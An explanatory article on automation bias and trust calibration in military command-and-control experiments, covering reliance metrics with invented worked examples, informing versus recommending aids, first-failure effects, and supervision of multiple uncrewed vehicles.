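# Automation bias and trust calibration in military command-and-control experiments

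## What automation bias and trust calibration mean, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computerised aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking its output. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in an aid matches its actual reliability. Researchers developed both ideas in fields such as aviation, shipping and industrial process control, where a crew watches an automatic system and must step in when it fails. Officers in military headquarters now face the same problem when software identifies targets, assigns weapons and drafts plans, because they must catch the mistakes in its advice.

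Command and control (C2) is the work of directing military forces, from assessing the situation and choosing an action to giving orders and following their execution. A decision aid, which military papers call a decision-support system, is software that gives an officer an assessment or a recommendation but leaves the decision to the officer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists uses for such software at almost every stage of C2, including telling friendly forces from enemy ones, routing units, allocating supplies and generating courses of action, which are candidate plans that say which forces do what, when and where. One such aid, the American Maven Smart System, combines computer vision with other data to identify targets. The paper reports that twenty people using it in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that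 had needed more than two thousand during Operation Iraqi Freedom. US Central Command reportedly used the same system in the 2026 war against Iran to put information before senior commanders in minutes, work that had once taken hours or days. Twenty people can hardly check by hand everything that two thousand once did, so much depends on how they treat the software's output.

### Errors of too much and too little reliance

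Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when an officer engages an airliner that the aid has labelled hostile. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no alert, as when an officer does not respond to a missile that is visible on radar. Omission errors often occur with complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

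Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The Patriot and USS *Vincennes* shootdowns give militaries their own reasons for concern. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses Army and Navy air-defence incidents alongside cases from Tesla, Boeing and Airbus.

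A single commission error does not prove automation bias, because the definition depends on how much reliance the aid's accuracy warrants. If an aid is right far more often than the officer and gives no visible sign when it is wrong, the officer does best to follow it every time, even though this will occasionally lead to a mistake. To call such a mistake bias, one would have to show that the officer could have checked the aid, had time to do so, and would have found the error. Similarly, overruling an aid that later proves right does not prove aversion, because the officer may have had good grounds at the time.

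### Why trust and reliance come apart

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the aid will perform as needed when the person is uncertain and has something to lose, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's advice. In Lee and See's model, beliefs about the aid shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance directly, rather than through trust.

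People can also rely on a source they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option available. An officer with forty radar tracks and no second source may be in a similar position. Someone who trusts an aid in general can still judge that it is wrong in a particular case.

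*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and intended reliance with how often they followed an AI's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A much older experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See describe, found the opposite of what a scale of complacency towards automation would predict. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on the scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on it appropriately. One reason they offer is that people may express high trust in a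 system because it agrees with them. A survey in which officers say they trust or distrust an aid is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with its advice.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See illustrate calibration with a graph that plots a person's trust in automation against the automation's capability. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads people to use the automation where they should not, and points below it represent distrust, which leads them to leave good automation unused.

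Trust can match an aid's capability on average and still be poorly calibrated in particular settings. For example, an aid might classify aircraft correctly 90% of the time over open sea and 60% of the time near a busy airport. If the two settings are equally common, an officer who expects 75% everywhere is right on average, but will accept too many of the aid's classifications near the airport and too few at sea. The officer's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the automation's capability produces only a small change in trust.

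Specificity is the extent to which a person trusts the right part of a system at the right time. An officer with high functional specificity who has learned that a system recognises vehicles well but estimates their numbers badly will trust its identifications and check its counts. An officer with low functional specificity trusts or distrusts the system as a whole. Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in the system's reliability. Trust should fall when jamming starts to degrade the sensors and recover when the jamming stops, but a person with low temporal specificity relies on the system's long-run record.

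Trust calibration is hard to measure with a questionnaire. People rate their trust on a scale of, say, one to seven, while an aid's reliability is a percentage, and nobody can say which rating is correct for an aid that is right 80% of the time. Experimenters who want to know whether reliance was appropriate therefore look at what people did with the aid's advice.

### The standard trial and its two rates

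In the usual trial, the participant gives an answer alone, sees the aid's advice, and then keeps or changes that answer. Schemmer and colleagues took the design from research on human advisers, in which one person, the judge, decides after hearing from another. Experimenters need the first answer to interpret the final one. If an officer and an aid both choose "hostile", the first answer shows whether the officer already held that view or changed to match the aid.

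The participant's first answer, the aid's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the advice agrees with the first answer. When all three answers are the same, researchers can't tell whether the participant relied on the aid or on their own judgement. When a participant drops an answer that the aid has just confirmed, it is doubtful whether the change counts as reliance. The remaining trials are the opportunity trials, in which the aid contradicts the first answer, so following the advice and rejecting it lead to different final answers.

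The over-reliance rate is the share of trials in which the person switches answers, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. The under-reliance rate is the share in which the person doesn't switch, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Many papers report the complements of these rates. "Relative self-reliance" is 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and "relative AI reliance" is 100% minus the under-reliance rate, according to the formulas in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

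The numbers in the following table are invented. An officer classifies 200 aircraft as friendly or hostile. The officer's first answers are right 70% of the time, and the aid is right 80% of the time.

| First answer | Advice | Trials | What the officer does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 112 | Keeps the answer | 112 |
| Right | Wrong | 28 | Switches in 7 | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
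| Wrong | Wrong | 12 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | | 157 |

The middle two rows are the opportunity trials, 76 in all. The officer over-relies in 7 of 28 cases and under-relies in 24 of 48. Clearly the larger problem is a reluctance to take good advice. But the picture changes with the way of counting:

| Way of counting | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity trials only | 7 of 28 = 25% | 24 of 48 = 50% |
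| All trials with wrong advice, or with right advice, in the denominator | 7 of 40 = 17.5% | 24 of 160 = 15% |
| The same, with shared wrong answers counted as over-reliance | 19 of 40 = 47.5% | 24 of 160 = 15% |
| Share of all 200 trials | 7 of 200 = 3.5% | 24 of 200 = 12% |

Leaving the agreeing trials in the denominator lowers both rates, and lowers under-reliance much more, because a competent officer and a competent aid so often agree on the right answer. The third row reverses the diagnosis because it attributes to the aid the 12 errors that the officer had already made and the aid did not correct. An officer who mostly ignores good advice therefore looks like one who accepts bad advice. Raees and Papangelis call this way of scoring reliance the traditional view, and 10 of their 22 studies use it. Another 10 use the narrower rates, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The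 distinction also matters for assigning responsibility, because an aid that leads an officer to abandon a right answer does harm that an aid repeating the officer's mistake does not.

The problem is also hard to see in other common measures. The officer's final answer matches the advice in 155 of 200 trials, an "agreement fraction" of 77.5%, which suggests heavy reliance. But the officer switched to the advice in only 31 of the 76 trials (41%) that began with a disagreement.

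Published military figures also depend on the denominator. In an experiment with West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the trials counted, compared with 9.0% for a similar sample of the public. When they confined a statistical model to trials with wrong advice, the estimates roughly doubled, to 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets' rate was less than half the public's in both comparisons. A commander who wants to know how often people follow wrong recommendations needs the second pair of figures.

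The standard trial always presents advice, so it can measure commission errors but not omission errors or complacency. Measuring those requires longer monitoring tasks in which the automation sometimes fails without warning. The trial also records that a person kept their first answer but not why, and the reason could equally be confidence in that answer or distrust of the machine. Because people must answer before they see the advice, they probably think harder than an officer whose screen shows the recommendation from the start. Raees and Papangelis found this multi-step form in 20 of their 22 studies. Twenty of the 22 also tested lay people or crowd workers, often on tasks unrelated to anything they knew, so the results are a weak basis for predictions about trained staff.

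### What good calibration is worth

The same officer is right 70% of the time alone and the aid 80%, and their errors are independent. If the officer always accepts the aid's advice, the officer is right 80% of the time. If the officer picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, the officer is wrong only when both are wrong, in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases, and so is right 94% of the time. Good judgement about when to follow the aid can therefore add at most 14 percentage points more than always accepting its advice.

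That 94% is a ceiling, and reaching it requires two conditions. First, the officer's and the aid's errors must be independent. If both read the same faulty radar picture, they will tend to fail on the same aircraft. If the officer also errs on every aircraft the aid gets wrong, the ceiling falls to 80% and the officer adds nothing. Second, the officer must be able to tell, case by case, which of them is right. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to spot, from random errors, which do not. If all errors are random, it is best to follow whichever of the officer and the aid is more accurate on average.

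Moderate reliance does not help in that situation. When the officer and aid disagree, the aid is right in 48 of 76 cases, or 63%. An officer who follows it in 63% of disagreements, with no clue as to when it is right, scores about 76% overall. That is worse than accepting everything, even though the rate of reliance seems well calibrated. An officer who follows the aid at the same rate but picks exactly the right cases scores 94%, which is 18 points higher.

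*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a method on this difference. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then compares the person's score with a baseline and a benchmark. The baseline is the score of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better, which is 80% here. The benchmark is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker who sees both recommendations and the details of each case. It is 94% here if those details always show which recommendation to follow.

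The invented officer got 157 of 200 cases right, or 78.5%, which is 15.5 points below the benchmark and slightly worse than the aid alone. Guo and colleagues' method splits this shortfall in two by calculating the best score the officer could have reached with the same number of switches, which was 31. If all 31 had been in the 48 cases where the aid was right and the officer wrong, the score would have been 171 of 200, or 85.5%. The officer therefore lost 8.5 points by switching too seldom (reliance loss) and 7 by making some of the switches in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

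By the traditional measure, this officer's main fault was over-reliance (47.5%, against 15% for under-reliance), yet the officer would have scored better by accepting every recommendation. Guo and colleagues report that researchers have found the same contradiction in real experiments. A team does worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but the traditional measure shows accepting bad advice as the main problem.

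Separating the two losses matters because they may need different remedies. An officer who underrates the aid may only need to see its accuracy on past cases. One who knows the accuracy and still switches at the wrong moments needs a better display, or a stronger reason to look closely at each case. The method can also count some errors as worse than others, whereas a percentage of right answers counts them all equally. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is far worse than letting a hostile one pass, it may be a mistake to follow an aid that is right in 63% of disagreements when it recommends firing, even though following it every time would give the most right answers.

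## Advice that recommends, advice that informs, and the aid's past record

Software in an air-defence post can pick up an aircraft on radar, label it hostile, advise the officer to engage it, or launch a missile itself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, treat these as four stages of human work that a machine can take over. Information acquisition is gathering and filtering data. Information analysis is combining the data into an assessment, such as an aircraft's identity. Action selection is choosing or recommending a response, and action implementation is carrying it out.

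A machine can also take over more or less of the work within a stage. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. At the assessment stage, a lower-level version displays all nearby traffic, while a higher-level version displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At the decision stage, the lower-level version offers options ("climb or turn left"), while the higher-level version gives a single instruction to climb. Stage and level together make up the degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over later stages or more of any one stage.

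Military aids often span several stages. Computer vision that marks vehicles in a drone image analyses information, while software that ranks those vehicles as targets and pairs each with a weapon selects actions. The distinction can also depend on the orders in force. If an officer may fire on any track labelled hostile, the label is close to a recommendation, although it is nominally only information.

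### Why a wrong recommendation does more harm

Suppose an airliner's transponder has failed and an aid mistakes the aircraft for a bomber. An aid that only informs might show the missing transponder signal next to the aircraft's speed, height and course. The officer has to combine these to reach an answer, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft is climbing along a civil air route. An aid that recommends engaging the aircraft supplies the answer at once. The same data may still be on the screen, but the officer now needs them only to check a conclusion that is probably right.

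Wickens gives several reasons why people cope badly when automation they depend on fails. They may not notice the failure, because they have stopped watching the process the machine handles. If they do notice, they may not understand the situation, partly because people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions a machine chose, and partly because many systems do not show what they are doing or why. Over time, people also lose the skill to do the job by hand, so an officer who has worked from recommendations for a year may be worse at identifying aircraft from raw data than one who has done it every day.

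Advice that only informs can still mislead an officer who weighs it carefully if it is false. Weighing it also takes time that an air-defence crew may not have. Whether informing is safer than recommending in practice is an empirical question, and the main experiments on it used military tasks.

### Aircraft identification, targeting and retargeting

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft with an aid that gave them status information about the aircraft, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was accurate, all three kinds of help were useful and none had a clear advantage. When it was inaccurate, the people who had only status information suffered least. The comparison with the group that received both matters most for designers, because it suggests that adding a recommendation to the same status information made people cope less well with the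 aid's errors.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) extended the comparison to targeting in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. In a "sensor to shooter" simulation, eighteen participants had to decide quickly which enemy unit to engage and which friendly unit should engage it. One of the four types of aid they used supplied information without recommending an engagement. The other three recommended engagements and differed in how far they narrowed the options. The aids were right in 80% of trials in one condition and 60% in the other.

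Participants made decisions faster with reliable automation than they did manually. At 80% reliability, wrong advice reduced the accuracy of their decisions more with all three recommending aids than with the informing aid. At 60%, the difference largely disappeared, and participants lost accuracy with the informing aid as well. The case for informing over recommending was therefore stronger at 80%. According to Wickens, an aid improves on unaided work when its reliability is above about 75%, a figure between the two conditions tested. An aid with 60% reliability may be a poor source whether it informs or recommends.

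Both experiments are small and used errors that the experimenters planted, but the effect was in the same direction in both. Rovira and colleagues concluded from it that designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations should give users information, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) applies the argument to decisions under a deadline. Her military evidence includes Tomahawk cruise missiles, which operators can redirect in flight when a more urgent target appears. Automation bias appeared there when the aid recommended a single solution. Cummings attributes this to people's tendency not to look for contradictory information once they have accepted a computer's solution as correct, a tendency that time pressure makes worse. She recommends giving machines the repetitive parts of such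 work and keeping the operator active in the decision. However, an operator who compares missiles personally takes longer, and a retargeting decision that comes too late is also a failure. Planners for several vehicles at once, discussed in later sections, involve the same trade-off on a larger scale.

### Does the pattern hold more widely?

Wickens argues that a higher degree of automation helps more when the machine works and hurts more when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The argument rests partly on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments from several fields. It used a rank correlation, which would be 1 if performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsened with every increase. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. The harm seemed to begin mainly when automation went from analysing information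 to selecting an action, the same two functions that Crocoll and Coury and Rovira and colleagues had compared.

In these experiments, "failure" meant that the automation broke down completely and people had to take the task back. The figure of −0.34 shows that operators working with heavy automation do the task poorly when they have to take over. It does not measure automation bias, and it gives little evidence about whether those operators would have noticed bad advice from a machine that kept running.

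In an experiment Wickens describes, participants moved a simulated robotic arm around obstacles towards a target, using three camera views. Some steered by hand, some followed an orange line that showed the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The automation worked perfectly during several hours of practice and six further trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates and the path led into a table. The warning that should have sounded near an obstacle also failed.

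The autopilot had given the best routine performance but led to the worst results on the seventh trial, measured by collisions with the table and entries into forbidden zones. The orange line gave a smaller benefit and did little harm when it was wrong. Steering along a line requires a person to keep looking at where the arm is going, which watching an autopilot does not. But the experiment compared an aid that informs with one that acts, and did not test an aid that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person, as most military aids do.

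Some evidence suggests that there is no sharp line between informing and recommending. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids for a process-control task. Only the most automated aid left people worse at returning to manual work, but complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, including the least automated, which diagnosed faults and left the response to the operator. Cues that only direct attention have a similar drawback. In search tasks with head-mounted displays, the most effective cue was also the one people more often followed blindly when it was wrong.

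A diagnosis counts as information analysis, but someone can still adopt it without looking at the evidence. Perhaps the important difference is between aids that state a conclusion and aids that leave the person to draw one. If so, changing an aid's advice from "engage" to "hostile" would make it only slightly safer. Displaying the speed, height and course instead would improve safety more.

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a broader objection. In a reply to Kaber, another researcher on levels of automation, they doubt that such experimental data can predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather study complex settings directly and derive design principles from what happens there. A headquarters has several staff members, several sources of information and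 superiors who ask questions, while the typical participant in an experiment works alone with one aid. The experiments give good grounds to expect trouble with recommendations, but they can't be used to forecast an error rate for a particular command post.

### The first failure after a good record

Experience with an aid changes how people treat its advice. The first-failure effect is people's poor response to an aid's first error after a run of correct outputs. Wickens attributes it to surprise, because the person has never seen the aid fail and does not expect it to.

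An aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two. Earlier comparisons had been unclear because people expected one kind of error more than the other, so this experiment made both unexpected. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. Those with an aid received perfect advice for several trials, so that they came to depend on it. Then the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. A control group worked without an aid.

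While the aid was correct, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. All three benefits shrank when it failed. Missing advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as a sign of complacency. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, which they interpret as a sign of automation bias and judge the more serious problem.

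A likely reason is that missing advice leaves the person with an unsolved problem, while wrong advice makes the problem look solved. An officer still has to identify a track if the screen leaves its identity blank, but can move on to the next one if the track is wrongly labeled "hostile". The result does not carry over well to alarms. If a warning system fails to detect a missile, the officer sees no blank field, and the screen looks the same as it does when there is no missile. Such omission errors could be at least as common as commission errors.

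The first-failure effect also occurs in experienced people. Wickens reports combined results from two experiments with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. They worked through several blocks of traffic with an aid that gave perfect recommendations for keeping aircraft apart. The aid then recommended a manoeuvre that would have solved one conflict but sent the aircraft into the path of another. The controllers could accept or reject this advice. On that first failure, they resolved markedly fewer conflicts than they had with correct advice.

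Half of them also had a display that showed the aircraft's heights from the side. An ordinary radar screen shows traffic from above, so a controller who receives advice to climb cannot easily see what lies overhead. With the side view, the first failure harmed performance much less, and routine performance was slightly better. Controllers with the display also answered more questions about the airspace correctly, such as the relative height of a given aircraft. So a recommending aid's errors can do less harm, provided that the data needed to catch them are visible and easy to read. But these experiments did not include an informing aid that failed, so they do not show how a recommendation with good supporting data compares with the data alone.

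The consistency of an aid's past reliability matters as well as its average. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people ran several tasks at once while an automated system monitored engine gauges. Those whose system had constant reliability missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. Similarly, people make more commission errors when an aid's advice is steadily accurate than when its accuracy varies. When accuracy varies, people learn that the aid can be wrong and keep checking. Deliberate failures in training may teach officers the same lesson without making the working aid less reliable.

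An aid's record also looks better to its users than it is, because they count only the errors they notice. Suppose an aid is wrong in 1% of cases, and an officer catches a fifth of these errors and never learns of the rest. To the officer, the aid appears to be wrong in only 0.2% of cases. Each unnoticed error looks like a success and gives the officer another reason not to check. Experimenters can tell participants about every mistake, but a unit that strikes the wrong building may not learn of it for weeks.

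### Is the problem a lack of attention?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, and explains both through attention. People have limited attention, and an automated task competes for it with manual tasks. When the aid has a good record, shifting attention away from it is sensible and usually has no bad consequences. That encourages the person to shift more attention away, which results in an omission or a commission error.

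The explanation fits the findings that complacency arises when people have several tasks to do at once, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. People who practice with an aid that is almost always right mostly learn that checking it is a waste of effort.

Wickens makes this idea more exact with a model of where people look. The chance that someone looks at a given part of a display rises with how much it stands out, how likely the person thinks it is that something will happen there, and how valuable the information is for the task. It falls with the effort of looking. An officer who has seen a hundred correct identifications sees almost no chance of finding a discrepancy in the raw radar data. If reaching those data means opening another window, the officer will seldom look, even though the data are valuable. Wickens says that a model of this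 kind accurately predicted how much of the harm on the failed trial of the robotic-arm experiment came from lapses in monitoring.

If inattention were the whole explanation, people who looked at the right data would catch the error. Some do not. In a second experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found three ways in which people came to follow a wrong diagnosis:

- Some had not checked all the readings that they needed.
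- Some had seen readings that contradicted the aid and discounted them.
- Some had looked at the contradictory readings without taking in what they meant, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing".

Only the first is a failure to look. The last is still a failure of attention in a wider sense, since a person can look at a number without taking it in, and it can fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account. Discounting is harder to fit, because a person who notices a contradiction and decides that the instrument must be at fault has paid attention and judged the aid more reliable. That may even be a reasonable judgement if the aid has been right a thousand times and the instrument sometimes fails.

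An experiment with airline pilots supports the same conclusion. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, gave pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other indicators showed a normal engine. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered supporting signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. The message seems to have changed what they believed they had seen, so a record of which instruments they looked at would not have revealed the error.

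Attention, then, explains a large part of automation bias but not all of it. Putting the raw data beside the recommendation, as in the air traffic experiments, helps people who would otherwise not have looked, but it helps less when an officer sees the contradiction and explains it away. A commander also cannot assume that an officer really checked a recommendation just because the log shows that the officer opened the radar data before approving it.

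### An aid that is right 99% of the time

As an aid improves, it makes fewer errors, but these results imply that people catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. The total number of uncaught errors can still fall, as it does between the first two rows of this table. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Aid is right in | Errors in 10,000 recommendations | Share the officer catches | Errors that get through |
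|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 99% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

The officer with the 99% aid catches only one error in five and would look careless in an experiment on automation bias. Yet far fewer errors get through than in the first row, where a more watchful officer has a weaker aid. Even if the officer with the 99% aid caught nothing, only 100 errors would get through. An officer with a 90% aid would have to catch more than 90% of its errors to let through fewer than that, as in the third row.

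Counting errors this way supports buying the better aid, but not describing the officer as a safeguard. In the second row, the aid alone would be right in 99% of cases, and the officer raises this to 99.2%, assuming they never overrule good advice. A ministry that approved the system on the understanding that a human would catch its mistakes should know that four out of five of them go through.

The first-failure effect also becomes more important. With a 99% aid whose errors fall at random, an officer has a 37% chance of handling 100 recommendations without meeting an error, and a 61% chance for 50. On a short deployment, many officers would never see the aid fail, and many of the others would see it fail only once. Wickens and colleagues created this situation deliberately by following a run of perfect trials with an unexpected failure. The targeting experiment by Rovira and colleagues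 is less representative of such an officer's experience because its aid was wrong in at least one trial out of five.

Checking also becomes less rewarding as the aid becomes more accurate. If a check takes two minutes and always finds an error where there is one, an officer with a 90% accurate aid spends 20 minutes for each error found. With a 99% accurate aid, it takes 200 minutes. Checking less is therefore sensible when the decisions are routine. When a strike could kill civilians, finding one error may be well worth 200 minutes, but officers have to choose deliberately to keep checking, since experience with the aid will lead them to check less. The remaining errors may also be harder to find, because improvements tend to remove the obvious ones first.

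The commission error is the result in this section that recent work with AI advice most clearly repeats, as in the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues. Their figures do not show whether information would have done less harm than a recommendation, or whether an aid's first error after a long reliable run does the most harm. The evidence on both points comes mainly from older aids whose errors the experimenters had scripted. A scripted error usually leaves a trace in data that the participant can read, just as an officer can compare a computer-vision label with the image. But if software has computed a target score from thousands of phone records, displaying the records will help only an officer who can work out from them what the score should have been.

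## Supervising many vehicles with an automated planner

One person can direct several drones, boats or ground robots at once if software does most of the planning. The operator sets the mission and its limits, such as an area to search and zones to avoid. An automated planner works out which vehicle should do which task, and by what route. The operator can accept the plan, edit it (for example, by sending a different drone to one of the targets) or replace it. The vehicles carry out the plan on their own until something changes, such as when a new target appears, and the planner then proposes a new plan.

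An automated planner recommends actions, so the evidence on wrong recommendations applies to it, though a plan is harder to check than a label on a radar track. An operator can quickly see that a route crosses a forbidden zone. But to judge whether the planner has found the best assignment of vehicles to tasks, the operator would have to compare it with the alternatives, and there are 720 ways to match six vehicles with six tasks.

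### How many vehicles one operator can handle

The usual estimate of an operator's capacity is fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich (2003) introduced in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It depends on how long a vehicle can work usefully without attention (neglect time) and how long the operator needs to get it working on its own again (interaction time).

vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

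If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four other drones while it flies, for a total of five (60 / 15 + 1 = 5).

This assumes the operator moves from one drone to the next without a pause. In practice, a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy or hasn't noticed that it needs help, and the operator may need time to recall what the drone was doing. Later versions of the formula add this waiting to the interaction time. With 15 seconds of waiting, the capacity falls to three drones: 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

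An operator near the limit has almost no time to check the planner. With five drones and no waiting, the interactions fill the whole 75-second cycle. With four drones, the operator has 15 spare seconds per cycle, less than four seconds per drone. Spending 15 seconds checking each plan would cut the capacity from five to three, just as waiting does. A service that buys a planner to give each operator more vehicles therefore depends on short interactions, and the easiest way to shorten one is to skip the check. Bad plans can also reduce capacity, because a vehicle on a bad route needs help sooner. If neglect time falls to 30 seconds, the operator can handle only three drones, even without waiting.

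How many vehicles people can manage in experiments depends on how much the vehicles do alone. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation than those with 8 or 12, whether targets appeared quickly or slowly. The missiles steered automatically, so this limit applied to people who did only high-level planning and supervision. Soldiers with other work may manage far fewer. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) report in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that early US Army research found soldiers' main tasks severely limited their ability to supervise even one uncrewed vehicle.

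Better displays do not easily solve the problem. Cummings and colleagues compared two ways of helping military personnel match missiles to missions. One display listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with simple filtering. The other showed the same information graphically, and a search algorithm narrowed the options. In preliminary results, users generally found that the detailed display caused too much work. The graphical display saved time partly by removing detail they would have used to check it, and users felt that it did not give them enough to understand the problem fully.

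### How often to replan

A planner that can produce a new schedule in seconds also creates work, because someone must decide whether to adopt each one. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) studied this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*. Participants supervised a simulated network of several kinds of vehicle, which used algorithms to divide tasks and choose routes. The software prompted participants to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

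Operators who ignored the scheduler's prompts and replanned rapidly at times of their own choosing increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity, which made the whole system perform worse. Operators who followed the prompts did better, and people with video-game experience tended to follow them. But participants chose whether to follow the prompts, and those who were already struggling may have replanned more often as a result. The experiment therefore does not show that making them follow the prompts would have solved the problem.

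In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) primed three groups of operators to have different levels of trust in the scheduler before simulated missions. The priming altered both the operators' initial trust and how it developed during the missions. Frequent gamers tended to trust the automation too much, and gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more.

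Gamers did well by cooperating with the planner in one experiment and trusted it too much in the other. These results are compatible, because an operator can save work by following the scheduler's timing for considering new plans and still look critically at each plan. The 10% gain applies only to gamers. A briefing that lowers everyone's trust could make people who already distrust the planner resist it more.

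### Showing the planner's reasons

The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to make planners easier to check by having them display their reasoning. Researchers call this agent transparency, where the agent is the software that recommends a plan. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five sets of experiments on it. Several used a model by Chen and colleagues with three levels of information: what the agent proposes, why, and the outcome it predicts, including how uncertain that prediction is.

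*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that bears most directly on reliance. Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one block for each level of transparency. In each block, Plan A was wrong in three missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent (what the commander wants the operation to achieve).

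At the lowest level, participants saw only the basic plan. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, in a text box and a chart. The highest level also showed the agent's uncertainty, with statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The table gives the acceptance and rejection rates from Bhaskara's review and two columns calculated from them.

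| What participants saw | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Accepted Plan A when it was wrong | Right choices over all eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 45% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 33% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 19% | 86% |

Accepting Plan A every time would have given 62.5% correct choices, so participants did better than the agent even without seeing its reasons. Seeing the reasons made them better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones, so they were telling the plans apart better rather than just becoming more sceptical. Also showing the uncertainty mostly helped them reject bad plans. It raised correct rejections by 14 points and correct acceptances by only 2, and the smaller difference was not statistically reliable.

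Mercado and colleagues also found that neither workload nor response time rose with transparency. This matters for fan-out because if explanations doubled the interaction time, the operator could supervise several fewer vehicles. But participants handled one mission decision at a time, so the result does not show that an operator with several plans waiting would read the explanations.

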